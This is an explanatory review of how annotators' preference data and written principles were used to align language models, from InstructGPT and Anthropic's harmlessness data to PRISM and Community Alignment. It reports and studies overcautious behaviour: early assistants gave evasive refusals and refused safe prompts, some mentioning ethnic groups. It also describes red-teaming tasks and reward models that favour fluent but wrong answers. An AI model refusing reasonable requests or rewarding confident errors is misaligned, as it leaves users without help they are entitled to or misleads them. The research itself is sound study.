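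InstructGPT lost skill at reading-comprehension tests while gaining skill at customers' tasks, which is largely an exchange of one capability for another. "Alignment tax" is a slightly misleading name for this loss because it suggests that the model became less capable by becoming more ethical, when annotators had put helpfulness first in labelling the training data. The experiment cannot show how much capability a model would lose if harmlessness came first in training.

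### Whose preferences

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their own preferences had shaped InstructGPT, along with those of the annotators and OpenAI's customers. "We are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", they wrote, since they had written the annotators' instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Customers may not want what is good for their own users. For example, a company might prefer a model that keeps people on its website for as long as possible. The customers were also not typical of the public, because for most of the project OpenAI chose them from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees.

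The researchers claimed only to have aligned a model to a particular group of people for a particular use, which is a much smaller claim than alignment with human values. They said that no system could suit everyone's preferences at once. The model was also aligned to users' intentions only indirectly, because annotators had to guess the intention from the prompt alone and judge the answer by rules that someone else had written.

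In Coyne's scheme of three roles for annotators, these annotators extended the designers' judgement. Coyne argues that OpenAI applied this role inconsistently, but does not treat the role as better or worse in itself. One complaint is that OpenAI seems to have treated annotators as independent sources of evidence in its screening tests on sensitive speech. This is fair for the question about which groups' sensitivities candidates could judge, but less fair for the flagging test, which measured agreement with the researchers' own labels and so is well suited to choosing annotators who extend the designers' judgement.

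Coyne also complains that the instructions were ambiguous. Annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which Coyne thinks left it unclear whether to apply company policy or personal judgement. That phrase is vague by itself, but the instructions also gave the definitions, examples and rules for trade-offs described above. All 19 annotators who answered the survey agreed that the instructions were clear, 11 of them strongly. The survey is weak evidence, since about half the team did not reply and people can find instructions clear but interpret them differently.

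The fuller text supports Coyne in another way, because it uses several standards. Annotators had to apply OpenAI's definitions, infer what the user wanted and predict which output was more likely to harm someone. For borderline cases, the guiding principle was "which output would you rather receive" from a customer assistant, and the last resort was their own best judgement. If a user wants a joke about a politician's weight, one annotator might reject a cruel joke because the definition of harmlessness calls for kindness, while another might choose it because they would rather receive it. The instructions support both choices, though this ambiguity is concentrated in the hard cases.

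The sentence Coyne quotes cannot show whether this ambiguity affected the training data. OpenAI's *InstructGPT* (2022), the project's public code page, describes the released instructions as those for the final evaluations. The instructions for the training data put helpfulness first, and OpenAI revised them during the project. The 73% agreement among annotators does not settle the question either, because most prompts were uncontroversial and annotators could have followed quite different standards on the sensitive ones without lowering the overall figure much.

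## Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, 2022

In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT to put helpfulness first and left refusals for later. That year, Anthropic collected separate sets of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, so researchers could train a model on either set or any mixture and see how the two aims affected each other. Anthropic also released the data, which let outsiders check what its annotators had rewarded.

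### Three words for one aim

The two terms come from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, in which Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) defined an AI system as aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". They chose these words because they were simple and memorable and seemed to cover most of what people want from an aligned system.

A helpful assistant attempts the task concisely, asks for missing details and redirects ill-informed requests. It might, for example, suggest another approach to someone who wants to build a website in assembly language, which is meant for low-level programming. An honest assistant gives accurate information, is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and does not claim abilities it lacks. A harmless assistant avoids offensive or discriminatory text, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb,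 and takes care with sensitive advice. Askell and colleagues added that what counts as harmful varies between people and cultures, and that whoever deploys a system must take responsibility for the definition.

Askell and colleagues treated both helpfulness and harmlessness as parts of alignment, although helpfulness can seem a matter of capability and harmlessness a matter of values. They described alignment as the extent to which an assistant and the people it serves rank outcomes the same way. If harm is never in a person's interest, and failing to do something in that person's interest always counts as harm, then helpfulness and harmlessness are the same requirement. The researchers separated them for a practical reason, which was that active harm is easier to recognise than a missing benefit. They thought honesty could also be reduced to the other two, since people value it, but considered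 it important enough to list separately. They also considered adding "handleable", for an assistant that responds to feedback and carries out instructions as intended.

Conflicts between helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness are harder to remove when more than one person is involved. An unwelcome truth may hurt someone but still serve their interests overall, so on this account the conflict is only apparent. But if one person wants a bomb to use against another, no assistant can serve them both. The harmlessness data would contain many requests like this, where helping one person means harming another.

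### Two tasks

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had annotators hold open-ended conversations with language models, most with 52 billion parameters. At each turn the annotator picked one of two replies, and the conversation continued from that reply. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

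For the helpfulness data, annotators asked for help with any task that involved text and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they did "red teaming", which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. For example, they tried to get help with a bank robbery or to provoke toxic language, and they picked the *more* harmful reply. In the resulting dataset, the less harmful reply counts as the preferred one.

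| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The first model, before any RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The best of several replies (usually 16), as scored by a reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained by RLHF, replaced about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |
| Total | 118,000 | 44,000 |

The helpfulness data improved as the models did, but nearly all the harmlessness data came from the first and weakest model. Annotators could indicate how strongly they preferred a reply. The researchers dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so a choice between two mild insults could count as much as a choice between an insult and instructions for a crime.

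Bai and colleagues did not collect a separate dataset for honesty because they expected other techniques to work better for it, but their guidance to annotators covered honesty in both the helpfulness and red-teaming tasks. They told annotators working on helpfulness that "lying isn't helpful". In a message to their regular annotators, they suggested treating factual errors as harmful when red teaming, and testing the model with nonsense questions, such as why it is important to include machine screws when cooking pasta.

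### The annotators' own definitions

The researchers said they wanted to find out whether their training methods worked, "not to define or prescribe" what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as good value as a smaller, more thoroughly checked dataset.

Anthropic narrowed the helpfulness task with detailed instructions. It told annotators to check facts, distrust web links, and favour replies that were polite and to the point. The assistant was also supposed to refuse highly inappropriate requests, so helpfulness included some harmlessness. In one example, a user asks how to introduce a new dog to the family cat. Anthropic criticised one reply for including a made-up statistic about pet owners, and another because the assistant claimed to have a son who was good with animals. For red teaming, Anthropic asked people to make the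 assistant say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful" things. It thus gave more guidance on helpfulness, the practical aim, than on harmlessness, the ethical one.

The crowd was also small. The researchers began with workers in the United States on Mechanical Turk, where about 20 people produced about 80% of the data. They assessed these workers by the sophistication and variety of their conversations, on the theory that someone who wrote well would also choose well. They later had a core group of around 30, about half hired through Upwork, and a larger group who mainly did red teaming. In a survey, 19 of 28 people in the core group and 94 of 115 in the larger group described themselves as white. The core group also discussed difficult cases with the researchers in a shared chat channel. These discussions were sensible management, but the annotators lacked the numbers and independence that make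 a crowd's judgment most reliable.

Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators on only about 63% of a sample of roughly 320 comparisons, though they suspected that the sample was unusually difficult. Corrected for chance, this agreement is 0.26, compared with 0.54 between OpenAI's researchers and annotators in the 2020 summarisation project. Much of the gap is probably due to OpenAI training its annotators to judge as its researchers did, which Anthropic deliberately chose not to do.

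Low agreement between annotators can reflect hard choices rather than careless work. When Bai and colleagues had annotators review each other's conversations, those who raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because the replies in better conversations were harder to choose between. But normally only the person holding the conversation recorded a choice, so later users of the data cannot tell whether it reflects a hard case, a mistake, or a real disagreement about what is harmful.

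### The aims in conflict

Bai and colleagues trained reward models on mixtures ranging from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data, in steps of 10%, each with 42,000 comparisons. A reward model trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other, so the rule it had learned was systematically wrong for that task.

For example, when a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, a reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons will tend to score working instructions above a refusal, because those comparisons mostly favour replies that do what the user asks. On the harmlessness test, the refusal is the better reply. A reward model trained only on harmlessness makes the opposite error, and may score an evasive reply above a good recipe.

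Mixing the data largely solved this for big reward models, which did well on both tests across a wide range of mixtures. The researchers suggested that a larger model is better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones, and can then apply a different standard to each. They also varied the weight of the harmlessness data in the loss:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{helpfulness loss} + \lambda \times \text{harmlessness loss}$$

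Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest model (13 million parameters) and by 1.5% for the largest. The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness was therefore partly due to limited capability, since a model that cannot recognise harmful requests has to be either too willing or too cautious with all requests.

The conflict was harder to resolve when the researchers trained the assistant itself. Many early versions gave the same exaggerated answer to anything slightly sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough, probably because harmlessness was much easier to learn. The assistant could score well on almost any red-teaming prompt by replying "I can't answer that", but being helpful required a different good answer every time.

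Collecting more data of the same kind would not have helped much, because annotators had chosen the more harmful reply at every turn. After the first exchange, the conversations rarely contained a sophisticated answer to a harmful request, so the model could learn what to avoid but seldom what to do instead. Bai and colleagues wanted the assistant to act more like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request is harmful and trying to talk the user out of it. As a partial remedy, they used more helpfulness prompts in the reinforcement learning stage. They recommended that future annotators pick the best reply instead of the worst, though in early trials people sometimes got confused when asked to both provoke harm and choose the least harmful reply.

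Helpfulness and harmlessness still conflicted to some extent. Models trained only for helpfulness were much easier to provoke into harmful replies, but annotators who judged only helpfulness preferred them to models trained for both. The researchers attributed this partly to how they had collected the data, but they also expected that caution would always make models slightly less useful.

Other skills did not conflict in this way. When Anthropic added OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries to the mixture, large reward models scored summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness as accurately as models trained on each kind of data separately. Here, values conflicted with capability only on requests where doing the task well was itself harmful.

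### Standard tests

The researchers also tested whether this training damaged other abilities, as OpenAI's findings on the "alignment tax" suggested it might. They used six standard tests of knowledge, common sense and reading, including HellaSwag, which OpenAI had also used. Small models got worse after RLHF, but the two largest, with about 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, did better on every test except TriviaQA. Bai and colleagues called this gain an "alignment bonus".

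The capability gain from RLHF was modest. Large models improved when the prompt contained only the question, but with worked examples in the prompt they did about as well as before. This suggests that RLHF made them better at understanding what was being asked, more than it taught them anything new. A programming test suggests the same. RLHF improved the large coding models even though the annotators' conversations contained very little code, but giving the models without RLHF a suitable prompt worked slightly better.

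Small models may have done poorly because the annotators had judged replies written almost entirely by models with 52 billion parameters, and a small model's replies look quite different. Bai and colleagues warned that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions. Multiple-choice tests are a poor way to detect the main drawback they had found, the refusal of reasonable requests, since a model can answer every question about photosynthesis and still refuse a request because it mentions alcohol.

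Honesty improved on TruthfulQA, but the reward models' worst mistakes were about honesty. In the most extreme case, a user asked how American presidential elections work. One reply said it did not know and suggested an internet search. The reward model strongly preferred the other reply, a fluent account with errors such as the wrong number of electors. Annotators had also often chosen replies with broken web links. When a model's errors are too subtle for annotators to notice, their choices can reward replies that sound correct but are not.

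### What counted as harmless

Other researchers soon used the data widely. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) counted more than 1,000 citations and 200 models trained on it. They also read the conversations. Nobody had defined harm for the annotators, so their questions ranged from bestiality to what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. Some questions, such as whether time flows only forward, were unlikely to provoke a harmful answer.

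The team then labelled 4,200 of the replies that the dataset marks as the harmless choice. They judged whether each reply was acceptable by itself, rather than whether it was better than its alternative.

| Type of "harmless" reply | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: it refuses for reasons of safety, or explains the harm | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: it is nonsense, repeats the question or fails to understand it | 44.5% |
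| Harmful: it does what was asked, or insults a group, but the alternative was worse | 43.7% |

The researchers labelled each reply only once, and another team might categorise some replies differently, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. The gap is also consistent with how Anthropic collected the data, since the replies came from an early model in conversations that annotators steered towards harm. In nearly half of cases, the text that represents an ethical aim in this dataset is a failure of capability.

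To see the effect on training, Chehbouni and colleagues used DPO to train three older models that had not had much safety training. They trained one version of each model on the helpfulness data alone and another on the full dataset. They then tested the models on unsafe prompts and on safe prompts that look dangerous.

| Model | Refused unsafe prompts: helpfulness data, full data | Refused safe prompts: helpfulness data, full data |
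|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1%, 61.2% | 0.1%, 33.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.4%, 44.2% | 0.1%, 16.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | 1.0%, 62.5% | 0.1%, 26.0% |

The harmlessness data clearly made the models refuse more, in both senses. The figures also overstate how often they refused, because a program counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also occur when a model has not understood. After training on the full data, the word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's replies.

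Refusals varied with the group a prompt mentioned. GPT-2 refused 92% of safe prompts about discrimination that contained "African American" and 20% of those that contained "older". Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the red-teaming conversations, and "old" and "young" are more common in the helpful ones, so a model may learn to associate some groups with harm. When the researchers removed every prompt that contained an identity term, GPT-2 refused fewer safe prompts (23%, down from 34%) but also fewer unsafe ones (49%, down from 61%). Pythia refused slightly more safe prompts.

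Chehbouni and colleagues argue that poor data causes much of the reported trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Of 100 prominent papers citing Anthropic's work, about half presented the trade-off as a consequence of making models safe. The two aims do conflict when a user asks how to kill someone, but a model that refuses a safe question because it mentions an ethnic group becomes less helpful without becoming more ethical. Their experiments support this argument, but they used small models, which Anthropic had already found handle the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data badly.

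### Looking for values in the data

Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, asked which human values Anthropic's dataset contains. They searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy, for the phrase "human value", labeled each paper they found with a value based on its theme, and grouped these values into seven categories. Five researchers then assigned one category to each of 6,501 conversations from the dataset. On a shared trial batch of 200, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.85.

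Information seeking, for practical and immediate purposes, came first at 37%, followed by wisdom and knowledge, for deeper understanding, at 31%. Duty and accountability accounted for 10%, civility and tolerance for 8%, empathy and helpfulness for about 6%, well-being and peace for about 6%, and justice and human and animal rights for 3%.

The team used these labels to train a classifier, a version of the language model RoBERTa. They ran it on all of Anthropic's data, OpenAI's comparisons of WebGPT's answers, and Alpaca GPT-4, a set of instructions with answers written by GPT-4. The classifier was about 80% accurate on held-out examples, and people who checked 500 of its labels accepted 84% of them.

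| Value, according to the classifier | Anthropic, preferred | Anthropic, rejected | WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

Obi and colleagues concluded that the datasets favour useful information over "prosocial" and civic values, and worried that models would have too few examples to learn justice or empathy from. Their conclusion is convincing as a description of what people talked about. The WebGPT dataset, for example, is a set of factual questions and unsurprisingly contains little about animal rights. Anthropic's dataset has much more material about prosocial and civic values than the others, with around 3,000 pairs in the justice category, although the classifier's error rate makes the count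 uncertain for such a rare category.

It is much weaker as an account of the values that annotators rewarded, as the two Anthropic columns show. The preferred and rejected conversations have almost exactly the same values. A reward model learns only from differences between the two, so a value that is equally common in both cannot explain why annotators chose as they did. The two conversations in each pair are identical up to the last reply, and the classifier read only the first 128 tokens, so in longer conversations it probably never reached the part that differed.

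The categories also describe the user's request more than the assistant's reply. Obi and colleagues filed a question about buying a slave under justice, though the assistant had only asked, "Are you sure you want to do that?" Under civility, they filed an exchange in which the user wanted to make society less beneficial to women and the preferred reply suggested calling women "Wombo". They rightly gave the second example as a reason to audit such data, but they still counted it as civility in their percentages.

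Later audits have mostly compared the replies within a pair. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) took a list of written principles and worked out which reply each one favoured. Where the principles conflict or do not apply, an annotator has to use discretion. The researchers found that annotators had a great deal of discretion in both Anthropic's data and a similar safety dataset, and that they often went against the principles even when the principles agreed. The researchers call such choices arbitrary, which may be too harsh for Anthropic's annotators, who had never seen the principles and had been told to use their own judgment.

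In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a method that searches for features that differ between replies and predict which one people prefer, so they did not have to choose values in advance. Anthropic's annotators tended to reject informality and jokes, while Reddit users liked them. Neither trait appears in the Value Imprint taxonomy. It is unclear whether a dislike of jokes is a value, a taste or a view about good service, and the papers that Kirk and colleagues reviewed were just as unclear about such distinctions.

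The data is still in use. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) includes it among six preference datasets and scores every pair on 66 values. For each value, a language model estimates the probability that a judge committed to that value would prefer the first reply, the second, or neither. This addresses the main weakness of Value Imprint, because a pair whose replies are equally just counts as "neither" rather than as evidence of justice.

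The data also contains plain errors. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) looked for choices that clashed with those in similar conversations. It flagged 8,500 records, about 5% of the training data, and had a language model compare each with the similar record it contradicted most. The model confirmed a contradiction in 41% of cases. The paper counts 3,873 flawed records, about 2.4% of the data, including some where annotators had preferred harmful instructions to a safe refusal. The search covered only the most suspicious records, so it will have missed others. Some contradictions may be legitimate, because two people with different ideas of harm will contradict each other, and one person may choose differently when judging helpfulness than when judging harmlessness.

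### Written principles in place of annotators

In a second Anthropic paper, *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) stopped asking people to judge harm and instead used around ten written principles, which they called a constitution. They kept human comparisons for helpfulness. They traced the earlier assistant's evasiveness to annotators who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and complained that with tens of thousands of labels, "no one can feasibly understand or summarize the collective impact".

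Training had two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answered a red-teaming prompt, usually in a harmful way. When asked for help hacking a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. The researchers then had the model criticise its answer using a principle and rewrite it. The model noted that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and advised against it in the new answer. The researchers repeated this several times with randomly chosen principles, then trained a fresh model on the final answers.

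In the second stage, this model wrote two replies to each harmful prompt, and a language model answered a multiple-choice question about which reply better fitted a principle. The researchers trained one reward model on these AI judgments and the human comparisons for helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning as before.

Annotators found the resulting assistant less harmful, at any given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human judgments of harm. The comparison is not quite even, because the researchers told these annotators to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, and the annotators who produced the earlier harmlessness data had no such instruction. Some of the improvement therefore comes from a better definition of the goal, and people might also have produced better data if they had worked from that definition. But a large part of the method's purpose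 was to write the definition down and to be able to change it without collecting thousands of new labels.

This division of labour kept human judgment for helpfulness and replaced it for harmlessness, the reverse of what one might expect. Anthropic chose it because a few sentences could express much of what it meant by harmlessness, but nobody could write down what makes a reply helpful across every possible task. People still influenced the ethical side by writing the red-teaming prompts and choosing the principles. The researchers called their choice of principles "fairly ad hoc" and thought a wider group should revise them, which Anthropic later tried with members of the public.

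Buyl and colleagues point out that the model applied one randomly chosen principle at a time, so the constitution did not specify which principle took priority when two conflicted. The balance between harmlessness and helpfulness also remained implicit, because a single reward model learned both from mixed data.

### Two reward models

Meta made that balance explicit. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, had annotators judge helpfulness and safety separately, and trained a reward model for each. The one for safety also learned from Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. Each reward model gives a reply a score between 0 and 1. If $R_h$ is the helpfulness score and $R_s$ the safety score, the score used in training is:

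$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag, or if } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The researchers had tagged prompts that might lead to unsafe replies. For those, only safety counts. For all other prompts only helpfulness counts, unless the reply itself looks dangerous. Here is the rule with invented scores for two prompts, the first without a tag and the second with one:

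| Prompt | Reply | $R_h$ | $R_s$ | Score used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I get wine out of a carpet? | Blot it, then use soapy water | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| | Mix bleach and ammonia | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| How do I get into a locked car? | Instructions for forcing the door | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| | Call a locksmith and bring proof of ownership | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| | "I can't help with that" | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

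In the carpet example, the helpfulness model scores the mixture that gives off toxic gas slightly higher than soapy water. But the mixture's safety score is below 0.15, so that score replaces its helpfulness score, and soapy water ranks first. Before using these scores, the researchers stretched them with the function $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which turns 0.80 into 1.39 and 0.05 into −2.94, then put them on a common scale and subtracted a penalty for drift.

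The result depends heavily on the safety threshold of 0.15. If the safety model had given the bleach reply 0.16, the reply's full helpfulness score of 0.85 would have counted and it would have won. On Meta's safety test, 89% of the replies that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe replies.

In the locked-car example, the flat refusal scores 0.95 and the advice to call a locksmith scores 0.90, although the advice is far more useful to someone who has left the keys inside. The rule gives helpfulness no weight on tagged prompts, so the assistant will probably still be evasive unless the people who judge safety give evasive replies lower scores.

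## Public input on model behaviour, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic hired annotators in 2022 to build a better assistant, and learning what the annotators themselves valued was at most a by-product. From 2023, several groups collected feedback mainly to find out what people want from a language model and how much they disagree. Two of these projects then turned the answers into rules for a model, so it matters both how well they measured people's values and who decided how to use the results.

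### PRISM

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Their samples in the United Kingdom and the United States roughly matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Prolific's other workers live mostly in Europe and North America, so the team ran 33 separate national studies, with quotas meant to give each region of the world a similar share. The participants were born in 75 countries and all spoke English. As a group, they were still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

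Participants first filled in a survey about their background and their experience with language models. They described their values and wrote an instruction telling an imaginary model how to behave. They also used sliders to show how much they cared about attributes including factual accuracy, fluency, helpfulness, safety, creativity, diversity and whether the model reflected their values.

The researchers then asked each participant to have six conversations with live models. Two could be about anything, two had to be about something important to the participant, such as religion or family, and two had to be about a subject that divided people in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which participants could not see, and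 the conversation continued with the highest-scoring model. Afterwards, participants rated how well that model's first answer had done on the attributes from the survey, and how much each attribute had influenced their choice. The researchers gave no guidance on what makes an answer good. They collected 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored answers.

Because every score links to a profile, researchers can compare what people said they cared about with what they liked in practice. The two were only weakly related. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the conversations, the models or the design of the task weakened the relationship. For example, if all four answers were fluent, even participants who cared a lot about fluency could not use it to choose between them.

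The survey also found much more agreement about the importance of capability than about the importance of value alignment. Average ratings for the importance of accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were between 86 and 89 out of 100, with fairly little spread. The average rating for whether a model should reflect the participant's values was 54, with many ratings well above or below that, so participants disagreed about whether they wanted value alignment at all.

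### Who is asked, and which model wins

Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models using a random walk that was more likely to move to a model that had often beaten the current one. A model's score is the share of time the walk spends there. If there were only two models, A and B, and A won 75% of their contests, the walk would spend about 75% of its time at A.

The ranking depended on who was judging and what the conversation was about. Compared with their overall positions, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans, a small Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model was seven places higher in Africa. Zephyr, a small open model, did very well in conversations about controversial subjects but poorly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Some of the regional differences may be due to chance, since rankings varied a lot between random samples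 of 100 people. Most regions outside the two main countries also had participants from only a few places.

OpenAI's GPT models ranked much lower among participants than on Chatbot Arena, the public comparison website, where people bring more coding and practical tasks. This may be partly because of how models handled sensitive subjects. Participants gave lower scores to refusals and, to a lesser degree, to phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", and higher scores to longer answers. But these features together explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

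The last experiment tested what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. The researchers drew a panel from the American sample, found the model its members had rated highest on average, and checked how other people had rated that model. They did this repeatedly with random panels of 10 to 100 people, and with panels of only men, only white people or only people aged 45 and over.

Small panels were more likely to choose a model that suited the population badly, and all-male panels made worse choices than mixed ones. All-white panels made better choices than representative panels for the population as a whole, but worse ones for people who were not white.

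A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose a 70% majority scores model A at 80 and model B at 76, while the other 30% score A at 66 and B at 74. A has the higher overall average, 75.8 to 75.4, and a panel drawn only from the majority will nearly always choose it. A mixed panel will find the two models almost equal and will sometimes choose B. Choosing B lowers the overall average by 0.4 points but raises the minority's score by 8. A developer who looked only at the overall average would conclude that the all-majority panel had chosen better.

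The most popular model in the American sample was the favourite 45% of the time when participants saw it beside up to three others. That is well above the 25% expected by chance among four models, but it still means that whichever model a developer picked, most people would have preferred another.

### What people wrote in their own words

Two years later, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed the 1,500 instructions, averaging about 40 words each, that PRISM's participants had written for the imaginary model. One researcher coded all the instructions against a list of values, and a second independently coded a tenth. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.49, so the percentages below are approximate.

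Nearly half the sample (49%) named truthfulness, far more than named any other value. The next most common were being helpful or friendly (23%), being useful (22%), politeness (22%) and keeping people safe (21%). The figure for truthfulness is high given that the responses were unprompted and only a few sentences long.

Most people simply asked for facts or accuracy. Of those who said more, some wanted the model to collect information from all sides and let them make up their own minds. Others wanted reliable sources, preferably a consensus of experts, or trusted scientific methods such as peer review. Some wanted the truth even if it was unpopular or offended people.

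Most questions, such as what the boiling point of water is, would not bring these ideas into conflict. But if a user asks whether COVID vaccines are safe, an answer based on expert consensus will satisfy one participant, while another will think it leaves out half the debate and a third will see the consensus as a sign of censorship. One PRISM participant did ask about this and considered the accurate answers propaganda. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that a single reward model is unlikely to capture all these meanings. That seems right for contested questions, but they give no counts for the different meanings, so it is hard to say how often the problem would arise.

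People disagreed openly on other matters. Among those who mentioned whether a model should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Some wanted a virtual friend, and one wanted a model to "create the illusion that it can empathize", while others found the idea creepy. Of those who mentioned safety restrictions, 65% were in favour and 23% against. Many people attached conditions, such as no abusive language unless the user asks for it, which they could not express just by choosing between two answers.

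The paper's broader finding, that most values were each requested by fewer than a quarter of people, needs more careful interpretation. Only 22% or 23% mentioned anything like helpfulness in their own words, but it was among the attributes that averaged 86 or more when the same survey asked everyone about them directly. People answering an open question mention what is on their minds and may leave out things they take for granted, as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale acknowledge. The low percentages are therefore poor evidence that people want different things. The disputes over human-like behaviour and safety restrictions are much better evidence of this.

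They also fact-checked 50 of the conversations. Twelve answers contained factual claims, and nine of those answers had at least one error. In two cases the participant picked the answer with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny, but it points to the same problem as Anthropic's data, where annotators sometimes rewarded errors they did not notice.

### Answers that nobody offered

People giving feedback can only choose among the answers they are shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want comfort that draws on their faith, and others would want secular advice. If all four candidate answers are secular, recruiting more annotators who are religious will not reveal this difference in preferences.

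The researchers, most of them at Meta, tested how common this is. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and, for each prompt, chose among a default answer from Meta's Llama model and three answers the researchers had selected to represent different values. The answers mainly contrasted traditional with secular values, and an emphasis on security with an emphasis on self-expression. These contrasts came from research on the World Values Survey.

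People's choices covered a wide range in every country, but the models' own answers covered a narrow one. When 21 leading models wrote freely in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards both secular values and self-expression, compared with 41% of the people. When researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one leaned towards traditional values 15% of the time on average. Asking a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

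Zhang and colleagues then showed that PRISM has the same gap, despite its varied participants. They had GPT-4o pick whichever of PRISM's answers better fitted a given value, such as tradition, and trained Llama models on these choices. The trained models expressed the value better than the untrained ones about half the time, no better than chance. When the candidate answers came from the request for diverse values, this rose to between 70% and 90%. GPT-4o both supplied the labels and judged the results, so the experiment is weak evidence of whether people would like the trained models, but it does show that PRISM's answers were too alike for the models to learn these preferences.

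Meta's Community Alignment dataset applied this remedy. It contains 233,319 comparisons, about two-thirds of them in languages other than English, by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. Annotators chose among four answers and, for 44% of the comparisons, also explained their choice in writing. They also had some choice over what to talk about. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of answers, so later users can see how the votes split, whereas Anthropic's earlier data recorded one person's choice. Zhang and colleagues released the results for research and did not report any change to a model that Meta offers the public.

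### Whether the answers are preferences

Better samples and better candidate answers will not help if people have no settled view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people often lack one on questions about values. They draw on research into political surveys from the 1960s onwards, which found that people asked the same question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many had no opinion and answered out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant.

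The researchers propose four tests of whether an annotator's judgment is stable: asking for a judgment of the same item again later, rewording the item without changing its meaning, changing the order in which answers appear, and checking the judgment against the same person's judgments of related items. These tests would not reveal that one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" while another takes it to mean "informative", because each annotator's judgments would be consistent.

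They applied the first test to PRISM, where some participants had, by chance, scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once. They found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points, and sorted them into four types:

| Type of response | Cases | Example, with the same person's scores | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no view but has to answer | 25 | A greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Leave out or count for less |
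| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact: the person misreads or misunderstands the task | 4 | A reply that only repeats the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference: the person has a real view, perhaps still forming | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | Use for training and preserve differences between people |

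The 57% figure covers only repeated answers whose scores differed widely, so it does not show that 57% of PRISM's ratings are meaningless. Participants also scored the opening answers side by side, so the same greeting may have scored 100 next to three poor replies and 50 next to three good ones. The largest group of cases consists of bland exchanges like the greeting, which are weak evidence about people's moral views.

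The second test used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts that meant the same thing in different words. In about 17% of cases, the same annotator's ratings of two such prompts were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of the same request.

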